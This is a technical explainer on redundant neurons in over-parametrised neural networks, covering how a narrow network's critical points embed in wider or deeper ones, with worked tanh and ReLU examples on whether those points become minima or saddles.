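# Redundant neurons in over-parametrised networks: whether training switches off spare capacity

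## Background: spare capacity and the three claims made about it

A neuron in an artificial neural network is redundant if one could remove it, adjusting the remaining weights if necessary, without changing what the network computes. Large networks can contain many redundant neurons. If training tends to produce them, that might explain why networks far bigger than their task seems to require still predict new data well.

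The simplest network in which the question arises has a single hidden layer and computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x).

The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. Each of the m terms is one hidden neuron, or unit. A unit multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights w, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve σ, the activation function. The result is the unit's activity, and the outgoing weight a sets how much that activity counts towards the output. Two activation functions are common in this literature: tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. A layer's width is its number of units, and a network's depth is its number of layers. In image and language models, convolutional filters and attention heads serve as the units.

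Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on the training examples, and gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples, which makes each step noisy. Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, so weights that do nothing to lower the loss move towards zero.

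### The puzzle of over-parametrisation

A network is over-parametrised when it has more weights than it seems to need, usually judged against the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, *Theory of Deep Learning IIb* (2018) counts about a million weights against 60,000 equations, one for each photograph. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, instead compare the number of units in the network with the number the target function requires. This comparison suits the question of redundant units better, because a network can have more weights than examples and still need every unit.

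Classical statistical theory gives no reason to expect good predictions from such networks. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that its guarantees cover collections of models with limited capacity, meaning limited ability to fit arbitrary data. They recount how Zhang and colleagues gave the training pictures random labels in 2017 and found that ordinary image classifiers fitted these almost perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same networks predicted new pictures well, and they did only slightly worse without weight decay and other common restraints. Two years later Belkin and colleagues described "double descent", in which a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, rises until the model can just fit the training set perfectly, and then falls again. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) varied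 the width of several image classifiers, in some cases from a quarter to four times the standard size, and found that test accuracy stayed level or improved as width increased.

### A chain of three claims

One proposed explanation is that a large trained network is in effect a small one. This explanation rests on three claims. The first is that some weight settings of the large network compute exactly what a smaller network computes, with the surplus units idle or copying others. The second is that the loss around these settings has flat directions, in which it does not change, because the weights of an idle unit can vary freely. The third is that training therefore ends at or near such a setting.

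The existence of a small solution does not show that training will find it. The solution may occupy little of the weight space, and training may never reach a flat region even if one exists. The lottery ticket hypothesis is a separate proposal about where the useful part of a network comes from. It holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork whose starting weights already suit the task.

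Proving all three claims would not show that the smaller of two networks that fit the data equally well will predict better. That assumption needs its own argument, because the classical theorems tie good prediction to the capacity of a whole collection of models, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties it to the simplicity of a single model.

### How a unit can be redundant

A network with three ReLU units, whose activities are h₁, h₂ and h₃, might have the output 2h₁ + 3h₂ + a₃h₃. If a₃ is zero, unit 3 is silent, so deleting it doesn't change the output. A unit is also silent if its activity is zero on every input.

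Now suppose a₃ is 4 and unit 3 has the same incoming weights as unit 2. Their activities are then equal, so unit 3 is a duplicate and the output is 2h₁ + 7h₂. Deleting unit 3 alone would change the output, but raising unit 2's outgoing weight from 3 to 7 would restore it.

Linear dependence is less obvious because the redundant unit need not copy another. Suppose the incoming weights of unit 3 are the sum of those of units 1 and 2, and both are active on every training input. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so h₃ = h₁ + h₂ throughout the training set, and two units with output 6h₁ + 7h₂ give the same result as all three. On a new input that switches off unit 1 but not the other two, the outputs of the three-unit and two-unit networks would differ, so a unit can be redundant on the training data and still affect predictions on other inputs.

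A test for one kind of redundancy can miss another. Casper and colleagues distinguish "prunable" units, which can be deleted, from units whose activities are linear combinations of others, and they show by construction that either kind can occur without the other. If the duplicate pair above has outgoing weights of 1,007 and −1,000, the weights still sum to 7 and one of the units is still superfluous, but deleting either one greatly changes the output. Conversely, a unit with an outgoing weight of zero can be deleted even if its activity is not a linear combination of the others, but a count of linearly independent activities (the rank of the activity matrix) would include it.

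For a single hidden layer of tanh units the list of possibilities is complete. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, builds on a 1992 theorem by Sussmann, which allows a smaller network to compute the same function for all inputs only in these cases:

- A unit has zero outgoing weight.
- A unit has zero incoming weights. Its activity is then a constant, which the output's own constant term can absorb.
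- Two units have the same incoming weights and bias (the constant that a unit adds to its sum), or the same ones with every sign reversed.

Removing and merging units until none of these conditions holds leaves the smallest possible network. The number of units left is the effective width of the original layer, which Farrugia-Roberts calls the rank. A short sorting procedure computes this number.

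But trained weights are seldom exactly zero or exactly equal, so experimenters have to choose a tolerance, which makes the problem much harder. Farrugia-Roberts proves that deciding whether a network of a given effective width lies within a given distance of the trained weights is NP-complete, so no fast exact method exists unless P = NP. His fast method gives only an upper bound on the smallest effective width within that distance.

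The first claim is not in dispute. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) describes three embeddings, which are rules for placing the weights of a smaller network inside a larger one so that both compute the same function.

### Flat directions, minima and saddles

The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape whose horizontal coordinates are the weights. A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero, so the ground is level. It is a minimum if no nearby point is lower, and a saddle if the ground falls in at least one direction, as on a mountain pass. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature at that point. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along its principal directions, and a zero eigenvalue marks a direction that is flat at least to second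 order.

A network with one unit and no activation function shows all of this. Let it compute f(x) = a·w·x, let the target be x, and let the loss be (aw − 1)². Every pair of weights with aw = 1 is a minimum, so the minima form a curve. At a = w = 1 the Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to raising one weight while lowering the other. The gradient also vanishes at a = w = 0, but the eigenvalues there are 2 and −2, so that point is a saddle, and the loss falls if both weights grow together. The loss is therefore curved at the saddle, where the unit outputs zero, and flat in one direction at the minima, where the network needs the unit.

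Flatness alone is therefore poor evidence of idle units, although idle units do imply some flatness. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) proves that every redundant weight setting lies on a straight line of settings that compute the same function. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, such a setting cannot be an isolated minimum. The first claim therefore implies at least one flat direction, but most of the flatness in a large network could have other causes. A million weights constrained by 60,000 equations leave a great deal of freedom whether or not any units are idle.

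In some models, flat directions can be sorted by origin. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) does this for networks whose units square their summed inputs. If the network has N inputs and p units, and the task needs p* units, a perfect solution has pp* − p*(p* + 1)/2 flat directions from a rotational symmetry that is present at any size. Another (N − p*)(p − p*) appear only when there are surplus units. With 100 inputs, 5 units and a task that needs 2, the symmetry accounts for 7 flat directions and the surplus units for 294. With only the 2 units needed, there is still one flat direction, which comes from the symmetry.

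The loss around trained networks is flat or nearly flat in many directions. According to *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* (2023), studies of points reached by SGD found large numbers of zero and near-zero Hessian eigenvalues. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) gives more specific evidence from the activities of individual units. In ReLU networks with one hidden layer, groups of units whose activities cancelled to a constant across the training data became more common as the network grew, and they appeared in nearly every weight setting examined. But the experiments sampled these settings at random, favouring those that better fitted the data and a prior assumption about the weights. The results therefore show that such groups are common in weight space, but gradient descent need not find them as often.

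People often state the second claim in terms of volume, arguing that good solutions fill more of the weight space, so training is more likely to find them. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) rejects this as a basic explanation, calling it either tautological or ill-defined, because whether a solution predicts well depends on data outside the training set. Farrugia-Roberts notes that exactly redundant settings of the weights have zero volume, just as a line has no area. An argument from volume therefore has to be about the neighbourhoods of those settings.

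### Where training ends, and how to test it

Ganguli (2023), in the recorded lecture *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*, makes a strong form of the third claim: the noise in SGD drives networks towards much simpler subnetworks with many dead or duplicate neurons. Two units with identical incoming weights, outgoing weights and biases receive identical gradients, so no later step of SGD can separate them. Random starting weights never have this property, and Ganguli's main question is why training is attracted towards weights that do. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, prove that under gradient flow, the limit of very small steps without noise, units that start out different can approach one another but never become identical in finite time.

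Checking whether training ends at the smallest solution requires knowing that solution's size, which nobody knows for photographs or text. Theorists therefore use a pair of networks, a teacher and a student. In the version used by Goldt and colleagues, a fixed teacher with M units labels random inputs, and a student with K units trains on those labels. If the teacher has no redundant units, the student needs M units to match it exactly, and the other K − M are surplus. Researchers can then examine what happened to those surplus units during training.

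A student network can be wide enough to represent its teacher's solution and still fail to find it in training. Şimşek and colleagues trained students on a teacher of width 4, from 50 random starts. Students of width 5 had one unit to spare, yet only a fraction of the runs reached a perfect fit. Students of width 45 reached one consistently. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) reports a similar result for deeper networks. The teacher had hidden layers of 4 and 2 units, and ten students of exactly that size all failed to match it. Extra width helped training. Students eight times as wide, after the researchers themselves pruned them, recovered the teacher plus one extra unit, with a loss at least eight orders of magnitude below that of the best exact-size student.

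Surplus units may thus be useful early in training, even where a compact solution exists. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, analyse a task in which the answer is the product of k unknown inputs out of D, each 1 or −1. Once the k inputs are known, a number of units proportional to k suffices, however large D is. But an idealised learner that must find them from gradients of fixed, limited precision has to start with a number of functionally different units that grows at least as fast as D to the power k − 2. *How does overparameterization affect features?* (2024) presents evidence that extra width can remain useful after training. Wide networks had features that several narrow ones combined did not capture, and these features were essential to the wide networks' performance.

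The teacher and student test works because the task is designed so that a smaller network can fit it exactly. With real data, there may be no such network, because each added unit may lower the loss a little further. In that case, no single network is "the smaller solution", and whether a unit is redundant depends on how much error one accepts.

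## How a smaller network fits inside a larger one

The weights of a narrow network correspond to lines and surfaces in the weight space of a wider one. Even when the narrow network's gradient is zero, the wide network's gradient is non-zero at some points on these lines and surfaces, so training cannot stop there.

### Three ways to add a unit

Fukumizu and colleagues describe three ways to widen a layer without changing the network's output on any input. A unit in the layer has incoming weights w and outgoing weight a.

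Splitting this unit means adding a second unit with the same incoming weights w and dividing the outgoing weight a between the two, as (1 − γ)a and γa. Their contributions add up to aσ(w·x) for any γ, including values outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, with γ = −1 the outgoing weights are 2a and −a.

The other two operations add a silent unit. The first sets the new unit's outgoing weight to zero and leaves its incoming weights free. The second sets the incoming weights so that the unit's activity is always zero, and leaves its outgoing weight free. For a tanh unit, this means setting the incoming weights and bias to zero, since tanh(0) = 0.

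In a deep network, each unit has one outgoing weight for every unit in the next layer, so the operations leave very different numbers of weights free. Suppose a layer receives input from 100 units, feeds 20, and gains ten surplus units. Ignoring biases, setting the surplus units' outgoing weights to zero leaves their 1,000 incoming weights free. Keeping the surplus units inactive leaves only their 200 outgoing weights free. Turning one existing unit into eleven copies also leaves 200 outgoing weights free.

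### The function 2·tanh(x) with two units

The function 2·tanh(x) needs one unit, with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 2. A network with two units and no biases computes a₁tanh(w₁x) + a₂tanh(w₂x). Writing its weights as (a₁, w₁, a₂, w₂), each operation gives a line of settings with output 2·tanh(x):

- (2 − t, 1, t, 1), where the second unit duplicates the first
- (2, 1, 0, s), where the second unit has zero outgoing weight
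- (2, 1, t, 0), where the second unit has zero incoming weight

The duplicate line crosses the second line at (2, 1, 0, 1), and the second crosses the third at (2, 1, 0, 0). Two symmetries produce further lines. Swapping the units leaves the output unchanged, and so does reversing the signs of both weights of a unit, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). This makes twelve lines, all connected. One can move along them from a setting where only the first unit contributes to one where only the second does, without changing the output.

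No other weights compute this function, by Sussmann's 1992 theorem, whose three conditions for redundancy correspond to the three operations. The theorem relies on a property of tanh. If a set of tanh units all have non-zero incoming weights, and no two have the same weights and bias or the same ones with every sign reversed, then a weighted sum of their activities is constant only if every coefficient is zero. For two units to compute 2·tanh(x), a₁tanh(w₁x) + a₂tanh(w₂x) − 2·tanh(x) must equal 0 for all x. The last term has a non-zero coefficient, so at least one of the two units must have incoming weight 1 or −1 to cancel it. The other unit must then be a duplicate (possibly with its signs reversed) or silent.

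In a tanh network without redundant units, only swapping units or reversing the signs of all of a unit's weights preserves the function, so a network with m units has exactly 2ᵐ × m! equivalent weight settings. For ten units that is about 3.7 billion, but they are separate points, and any path between them passes through settings that compute a different function. Adding a surplus unit turns these points into continuous families of settings that all compute the same function.

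In *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fukumizu and Amari (1999) calculate the dimensions of these families for tanh networks with biases and a single output. With 10 inputs and one surplus unit, the family with zero outgoing weight has 11 dimensions, one for each incoming weight and one for the bias. The family with zero incoming weights has two, because the output's constant term can offset the surplus unit's constant activity. The family of duplicates still has only one dimension. They add that a 1994 result by Kůrková and Kainen extends the classification to many other activation functions, including the logistic and Gaussian.

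Sussmann's list covers networks that agree on every input, but training compares outputs only on the examples. For the two-unit network, three examples give three equations in four weights, so other weight settings can produce the same three outputs but a different function between the examples. A wide network that fits its training data perfectly therefore need not compute the same function as the narrow network, even when the narrow network also fits the data.

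### Which of these points are critical

If the training targets come from 2·tanh(x), the loss is zero everywhere on the lines. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so every point in all three families is a minimum.

When the narrow network fits the data imperfectly, the answer depends on the gradient. Let eₙ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on example n. For half the squared error, this is the output minus the target. The gradients for unit j are then

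∂L/∂aⱼ = Σₙ eₙ σ(wⱼ·xₙ)

∂L/∂wⱼ = aⱼ Σₙ eₙ σ′(wⱼ·xₙ) xₙ

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function.

Fukumizu and Amari used these formulas to prove that splitting preserves critical points. At a critical point of the narrow network, both gradients are zero for every unit. Splitting a unit with weights a and w leaves the output and the error eₙ unchanged on every example, so the gradients of all the other units remain zero. Each copy's outgoing gradient is Σₙ eₙ σ(w·xₙ), the same as the original unit's, so it is zero. Its incoming gradient is the original's multiplied by the copy's share of the outgoing weight, 1 − γ or γ, so it is also zero. This holds for every γ, so if a is not zero, one critical point of the narrow network becomes a line of critical points of the wide one.

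The argument fails for most silent units. For example, with training inputs 1, 2 and 3 and targets 1.635, 1.533 and 2.287, the one-unit network has a local minimum at a = 2 and w = 1, where its errors are about −0.112, 0.395 and −0.297. At the point (2, 1, 1, 0) in the two-unit network, the second unit has zero incoming weight. The derivative of the loss with respect to w₂ is a₂ Σₙ eₙxₙ, or about −0.21, so raising w₂ lowers the loss. At (2, 1, 0, 0.5), the second unit has zero outgoing weight, and the derivative with respect to a₂ is about −0.02. At both points the two-unit network computes the same function as the one-unit network at its local minimum, but gradient descent would move away from either point.

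| Family | Weights | If the loss is zero | If the loss is not zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | (2 − t, 1, t, 1) | all minima | all critical |
| Zero outgoing weight | (2, 1, 0, s) | all minima | in general critical only at s = 0, 1 and −1 |
| Zero incoming weight | (2, 1, t, 0) | all minima | in general critical only at t = 0 |

The second family crosses the duplicate line at s = 1 and its sign-reversed counterpart at s = −1. The only critical point that does not come from duplication is therefore (2, 1, 0, 0), where the surplus unit has no incoming or outgoing weight. If the units have biases, this point becomes a line too. When the output has a constant term, a network's errors sum to zero at a critical point. A new unit with no incoming or outgoing weight can then have any bias, because its constant activity multiplies a sum that is zero.

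When a unit has several outgoing weights, its copies must share every one of them in the same proportion to preserve a critical point. Suppose a unit feeds two outputs with weights 2 and 6. Giving each copy the weights 1 and 3 preserves the critical point. Giving the first copy 2 and 0 and the second 0 and 6 leaves the function unchanged, but the gradient is generally non-zero. The narrow network's critical point guarantees only that the two outputs' contributions to the gradient for the incoming weights sum to zero, and this split sends them to different copies. The duplicates that preserve the critical point therefore form a smaller set than those that preserve the function.

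Such a critical point can be either a minimum or a saddle, depending on the data and on γ.

### The extra freedom of ReLU

A ReLU unit satisfies σ(βz) = βσ(z) for any positive β, so a duplicate need not have the same incoming weights as the original. It can have incoming weights βw and outgoing weight γa if the original's outgoing weight becomes (1 − βγ)a. For example, 2·ReLU(x) can come from one unit with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 1, and another with incoming weight 4 and outgoing weight ¼. The gradients of the rescaled copy are multiples of the original's, so they are zero at a critical point. Varying β as well as γ turns the line of critical duplicates into a two-dimensional surface.

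A unit can be silent over a wider range of weights with ReLU than with tanh. A tanh unit without a bias has zero activity on every input only if its incoming weights are all zero. A ReLU unit has zero activity on the training set whenever its summed input is negative on every example, which a sufficiently negative bias ensures. Its slope is then also zero on every example, so the gradients for its incoming and outgoing weights are zero, whatever the outgoing weight is. As Fukumizu and colleagues point out, small changes to any of its weights leave the training loss unchanged, unlike in the tanh case. The unit may still be active on inputs outside the training data.

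The incoming weights of ReLU copies do not have to stay parallel. If two copies have incoming weights w and equal outgoing weights, their incoming weights can be changed to w + d and w − d without changing the network's output on the training set, provided d is small enough that each training example still turns both units on or both off. The two changes then cancel in the sum.

For ReLU the three operations, even with rescaling, do not exhaust the possibilities. Consider

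ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) = −1.

The first two terms add up to x and the last two to −(x + 1), so the sum is −1 for every x. None of the four units is silent, and none is a rescaled copy of another. Still, deleting all four and lowering the output's constant term by 1 would leave the network's output unchanged. The sampling experiments on ReLU networks found such groups more often as width grew.

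### Deep networks, convolution and attention

Splitting a unit works the same way in a deep network. The next layer receives the same sums, so all later activities are unchanged. In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, the two copies receive 1 − γ and γ times the error signal of the unit they replace, and every other unit receives the same signal as before. A weight's gradient is the activity of the unit it comes from times the error signal of the unit it goes to, summed over the examples. Every gradient in the wide network is therefore a multiple of one in the narrow network, so if all the narrow network's gradients are zero, all the wide network's are too.

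Fukumizu and colleagues had proved this for networks of any depth. *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) generalised it as the embedding principle, which states that every critical point of a narrower network has at least one counterpart, with the same output function, in the loss landscape of any wider fully connected network of the same depth. The principle holds for any training data and any differentiable loss and activation function, and for ReLU once one chooses a slope at its kink.

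Each added unit normally brings at least one flat direction. In the 2021 study, researchers checked this by training a network with two hidden units on Iris, a small data set of flower measurements, until its gradient was almost zero. They then split a unit to obtain networks of width 3 and 4, and each split added one zero eigenvalue to the Hessian. This flatness appears whenever a narrower network has a critical point at which each layer has some non-zero outgoing weights, even if there are no more weights than training examples. Having more weights than examples gives a separate kind of freedom. Cooper put this at m − n dimensions in 2021 for a network with m weights and one output that fits n examples exactly.

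For a very small problem, one can list the embedded critical points. Repeated training of tanh networks on a one-dimensional data set found one critical point at width 1 and two at width 2. All three can be embedded in a network of width 3, and training at that width found one more that cannot be obtained from a narrower network. The known critical points of the width-3 network therefore form four groups, each with its own loss and output function.

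Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Principle*, extend the construction to silent units with zero incoming and outgoing weights and an arbitrary bias, and to more general embeddings that change several layers together. They roughly estimate the dimension of the resulting critical sets as the total number of added units plus, for each pair of neighbouring layers, the product of the numbers of units added to them. Adding ten units to each of three consecutive hidden layers gives 30 + 100 + 100 = 230 dimensions, of which splitting units one at a time accounts for only 30. In networks with more than one hidden layer, the larger sets are generally curved.

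The proof requires only that the layer adds up the contributions of its units, and that each contribution is an activity multiplied by outgoing weights, so a unit need not be a single neuron. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, use this to cover convolutional and attention layers with the same theorem. Splitting a convolutional filter means copying it and dividing the weights that carry its output to the next layer.

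Attention heads let a language model combine information from different positions in a text. Each head computes softmax(ZQKᵀZᵀ)ZV, where the rows of Z represent the positions, the matrices Q and K determine how strongly each position draws on the others, and V converts the combined information into the head's output. One can split a head into two by copying Q and K to both and giving one (1 − γ)V and the other γV.

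Silent heads are less straightforward. The 2026 theorem allows a silent unit to be added at a critical point if some choice of incoming weights makes its activity zero on every input. No choice of Q and K does this for a softmax head, because its attention weights always sum to one. Even when Q and K are zero, the head averages over the positions. Setting V to zero silences the head, but the gradient for V is in general not zero, so training would make the head active. The condition holds for linear attention, which omits the softmax.

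The same theorem gives larger families of critical points for ReLU units and for linear units. In the linear case, a unit's incoming weights can be any combination of the other units' incoming weights. The saddles that the 2026 study observed along training paths belonged to these larger families or to the silent-unit family, not to plain duplicates with identical incoming weights.

### Classification, where the loss has no minimum

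Critical points are of little help in analysing some classifiers. A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous, which means that multiplying all its weights by a positive number multiplies its output by a power of that number. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the weights lowers the usual classification losses, so the loss approaches zero without reaching it. From then on, training can converge only to a direction in weight space.

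Earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky linked that direction to a different problem, which is to find the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that put every example on the correct side with a margin of at least 1. Weights that satisfy the first-order conditions for this problem, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, correspond to critical points. An embedding here has to preserve the size of the weights as well as the function.

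Ordinary splitting fails this requirement because it can change the sum of squared weights. Take a ReLU unit with incoming and outgoing weight 5, whose squares sum to 50. Two copies with incoming weight 5 and outgoing weight 2.5 compute the same function, but their squares sum to 62.5. In *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem*, Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2025) instead multiply both the incoming and the outgoing weights of copy i by a number cᵢ, where the squares of these numbers sum to 1. If the numbers are 0.6 and 0.8, both weights are 3 in one copy and 4 in the other. The output is unchanged because 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 5 × 5, and the squares of the weights still sum to 50.

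Splitting neurons into copies provably maps KKT points of the narrow network to KKT points of the wide one, for networks with any number of hidden layers. If the wide network starts at the split version of the narrow network's starting weights, gradient flow keeps the two matched throughout training. Random starting weights do not satisfy that condition, so the theorem does not show that an ordinary wide network will follow a narrow one. It also shows that a penalty on squared weights does not favour merging the copies, since its value is the same before and after the split.

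### Adding a layer

A deep network can compute the same function as a shallower one if the extra layer passes its input on. Bai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Principle in Depth for the Loss Landscape Analysis*, do this by keeping every unit of the new layer on a linear part of its activation function. The layer then acts as a matrix multiplication, which the next layer can undo or absorb.

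Suppose a layer with activities h feeds a layer that computes σ(Wh + b). A new ReLU layer inserted between them computes ReLU(Ah + c), and the following layer's weights and biases change to B and d. If every component of Ah + c is positive, the new layer outputs Ah + c, and the original output stays the same as long as BA = W and Bc + d = b. When h comes from a ReLU layer, its components are never negative, so a new layer of the same width can compute ReLU(h + 1) = h + 1 on every input. The following layer's weights then stay the same, and its biases change to cancel the added constant.

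The new layer can be narrower, as long as it has at least as many units as the smaller of its two neighbours, which is enough for the product BA to equal any W. With a narrower layer, the sums may be positive on the training inputs and negative on some others, so the deep and shallow networks may disagree on new data. Bai and colleagues prove that the outputs match on the training inputs and in some neighbourhood of each. Critical points of the shallow network again become sets of critical points of the deeper one.

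The tanh curve has no straight part, so for tanh networks the result is only approximate. Scaling down the incoming sums brings them close to zero, where tanh is almost linear, and scaling up the next layer's weights compensates. With a scaling factor of 0.1, an activity of 1 comes through as tanh(0.1)/0.1, or about 0.997. A smaller factor reduces the error but does not remove it. Residual networks avoid the problem because they add a layer's input to its output, so a layer whose own contribution is zero passes its input on exactly, whatever the activation function.

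These embeddings depend on the training data, unlike splitting, where the duplicate pair computes the same function as the original unit on any data set. A surplus layer has to stay linear on every training example, so each new example adds a constraint. Bai and colleagues prove that enlarging the training set can shrink, but never enlarge, the set of deep-network weights that reproduce a given shallow network in this way.

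In a redundant layer of this kind, all the units can be active and different from one another. The layer is redundant only because together they apply a linear map, so finding it requires testing whether the layer acts linearly on the data. If it does, multiplying its weight matrix into the next layer's removes it.

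## When an embedded solution traps training and when it lets go

Splitting a unit turns one critical point of a narrow network into a line of critical points of a wider one. Training can stay on this line only where the loss does not fall in any direction. We can find those places by moving the two copies of the unit slightly apart and checking how the loss changes.

### Moving the copies apart

Let the original unit have incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, and let its copies have outgoing weights (1 − γ)a and γa. Now change the incoming weights of the first copy to w − γδ and those of the second to w + (1 − γ)δ. The copies are then δ apart, but the average of their incoming weights, weighted by their shares of a, is still w. To first order the output stays the same. To second order, the output on example n changes by

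½ a σ″(w·xₙ)(δ·xₙ)² × [(1 − γ)γ² + γ(1 − γ)²],

where σ″ is the second derivative of the activation function. The bracket simplifies to γ(1 − γ). Multiplying by eₙ, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and summing over the examples gives the change in the loss:

½ γ(1 − γ) δᵀBδ, with B = a Σₙ eₙ σ″(w·xₙ) xₙxₙᵀ.

B is a symmetric matrix with one row and one column for each incoming weight. If the loss is an average over the examples, the sum in B becomes an average too.

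The one-unit tanh network from the earlier example, with its local minimum at a = 2 and w = 1, has one incoming weight, so B is a single number, about −0.18. Suppose the two copies of the unit share the outgoing weight equally and their incoming weights move to 1.1 and 0.9. The formula predicts that the loss falls by about 0.0009, and direct calculation gives a fall from 0.1284 to 0.1275. The separated pair has a slightly lower output than the single unit on all three inputs. This reduces the loss on input 2, where the output was too high, by more than it increases the loss on the other two.

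With γ = −1, the outgoing weights are 4 and −2, and γ(1 − γ) is −2 instead of the ¼ given by equal shares. The loss now rises when the copies separate, so training cannot leave this point. It can leave the point with equal shares, even though the network computes the same function at both.

### Minimum or saddle

For a network with one output, this test settles the matter. Any other small change to the copies either acts like a change to the original unit, which cannot lower the loss at a minimum of the narrow network, or shifts outgoing weight between the copies, which has no effect while they coincide. The result depends on the signs of B's eigenvalues:

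| B | Both shares positive (γ between 0 and 1) | One share negative |
|---|---|---|
| All eigenvalues positive | minimum | saddle |
| All eigenvalues negative | saddle | minimum |
| Eigenvalues of both signs | saddle | saddle |
| Zero because the fit is exact | minimum | minimum |

Fukumizu and Amari proved the cases with an imperfect fit, assuming that the narrow network's Hessian has only positive eigenvalues. At γ = 0 and γ = 1 the formula gives zero, but these points are saddles too, because points with a lower loss lie arbitrarily close to them.

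They also proved that a surplus unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are both zero always gives a saddle when the fit is imperfect. In the example, this is the point (2, 1, 0, 0). Near this point the loss changes by about −0.21a₂w₂, so it falls if the surplus unit's two weights move away from zero with the same sign.

*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) extends the classification to any number of copies. If B has only positive eigenvalues, the point is a minimum when every copy has a positive share and a saddle otherwise. If B has only negative eigenvalues, the point is a minimum only when exactly one share is positive and all the others are negative. Three copies with shares 0.5, 0.7 and −0.2 meet neither condition, and they give a saddle for any nonzero B.

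B can also be zero when the fit is imperfect. In that case, if the unit's activity stays constant under small changes to its incoming weights, splitting gives only minima. If some small change would make its activity correlate with the errors, at least part of the set consists of saddles. Splitting a saddle of the narrow network always gives saddles, because the copies can move together along the original unit's path of descent.

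Minima on the line become less likely as the number of incoming weights grows, because every eigenvalue of B must have the same sign. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, measured how often training ends at such a minimum. They trained networks of one to five hidden units on a function of two inputs, from many random starts. Without biases, between 10% and 30% of runs converged to a network with exact duplicate units and the same loss as a narrower network. These runs did end at a compact solution, but it fitted the data imperfectly and wasted a unit. Almost all of these cases disappeared when the units had biases.

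When a network has several outputs, the copies can also lower the loss by specialising in different outputs. The earlier unit feeds two outputs with weights 2 and 6. Before multiplying by the outgoing weight, output k contributes Fₖ = Σₙ eₙₖ σ′(w·xₙ)xₙ to the gradient with respect to the unit's incoming weights. At a critical point 2F₁ + 6F₂ = 0, which holds, for example, when F₁ = 3 and F₂ = −1. If we split the unit equally, move an amount t of the output-1 weight from the second copy to the first, and shift their incoming weights by s and −s, the loss changes by 6ts + ½Bs². With B = 10, t = 0.1 and s = −0.01, the loss falls by 0.0055 even though B is positive.

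Fukumizu and colleagues prove that if any Fₖ is non-zero and B's eigenvalues all have the same sign, every split that gives each copy a non-zero share of the outgoing weights is a saddle. The same holds if B has eigenvalues of both signs. A hidden unit in a deep network usually feeds many units, so a minimum would need all of the corresponding sums to be zero. Petzka and Sminchisescu argued in 2021 that this is extremely unlikely in practice.

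### ReLU units

A ReLU has no curvature away from its kink, so B is zero unless a training example falls exactly on the kink. If the network has several outputs and some Fₖ is non-zero, duplicating a unit can still produce a saddle. With one output and no example on the kink, F is zero at every critical point where the unit has a non-zero outgoing weight. Moving the copies slightly apart then leaves the loss unchanged, so an imperfect small solution that would become a saddle in a tanh network can remain a minimum in a ReLU network.

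*Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (Wu, Şimşek and Ged, 2025) identifies the units that make escape possible and calls them escape neurons. In a network with one output, an escape neuron has zero outgoing weight, and some small rotation of its incoming weights makes its activity correlate with the errors without changing the loss to first order. A critical point of such a network is a local minimum exactly when it has no escape neurons. With several outputs, having no escape neurons still guarantees a local minimum.

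Splitting a unit at a minimum without escape neurons gives another minimum if all the shares are positive. Negative shares also give a minimum, unless an example on the kink makes the loss rise on both sides in a V shape. A negative share turns that V upside down, so the point is no longer critical. This is compatible with the saddle theorem of Fukumizu and colleagues. The theorem requires a non-zero F, and F is zero at a minimum without escape neurons if no example lies on a kink.

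Training cannot use dead units, which are inactive on every training example, to escape a poor solution. Fukumizu and colleagues prove that adding such ReLU units to a narrow network turns any minimum of that network into a minimum of the wide one, however badly it fits. Wu and colleagues trained 50 ReLU units on five examples, starting from very small weights, and the loss stalled three times. At the first two plateaus, some units still had tiny weights but were active on at least one example, and their weights grew as the loss fell again. At the third plateau no such units remained, and the network was at a local minimum.

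### When the small solution fits exactly

If the narrow network fits every example exactly, all the errors eₙ are zero, and so are B and F. Every embedded point is then a minimum, as in the earlier 2·tanh(x) example. Fukumizu and colleagues call these points semi-flat minima, meaning that the loss is constant along some directions and can rise along others.

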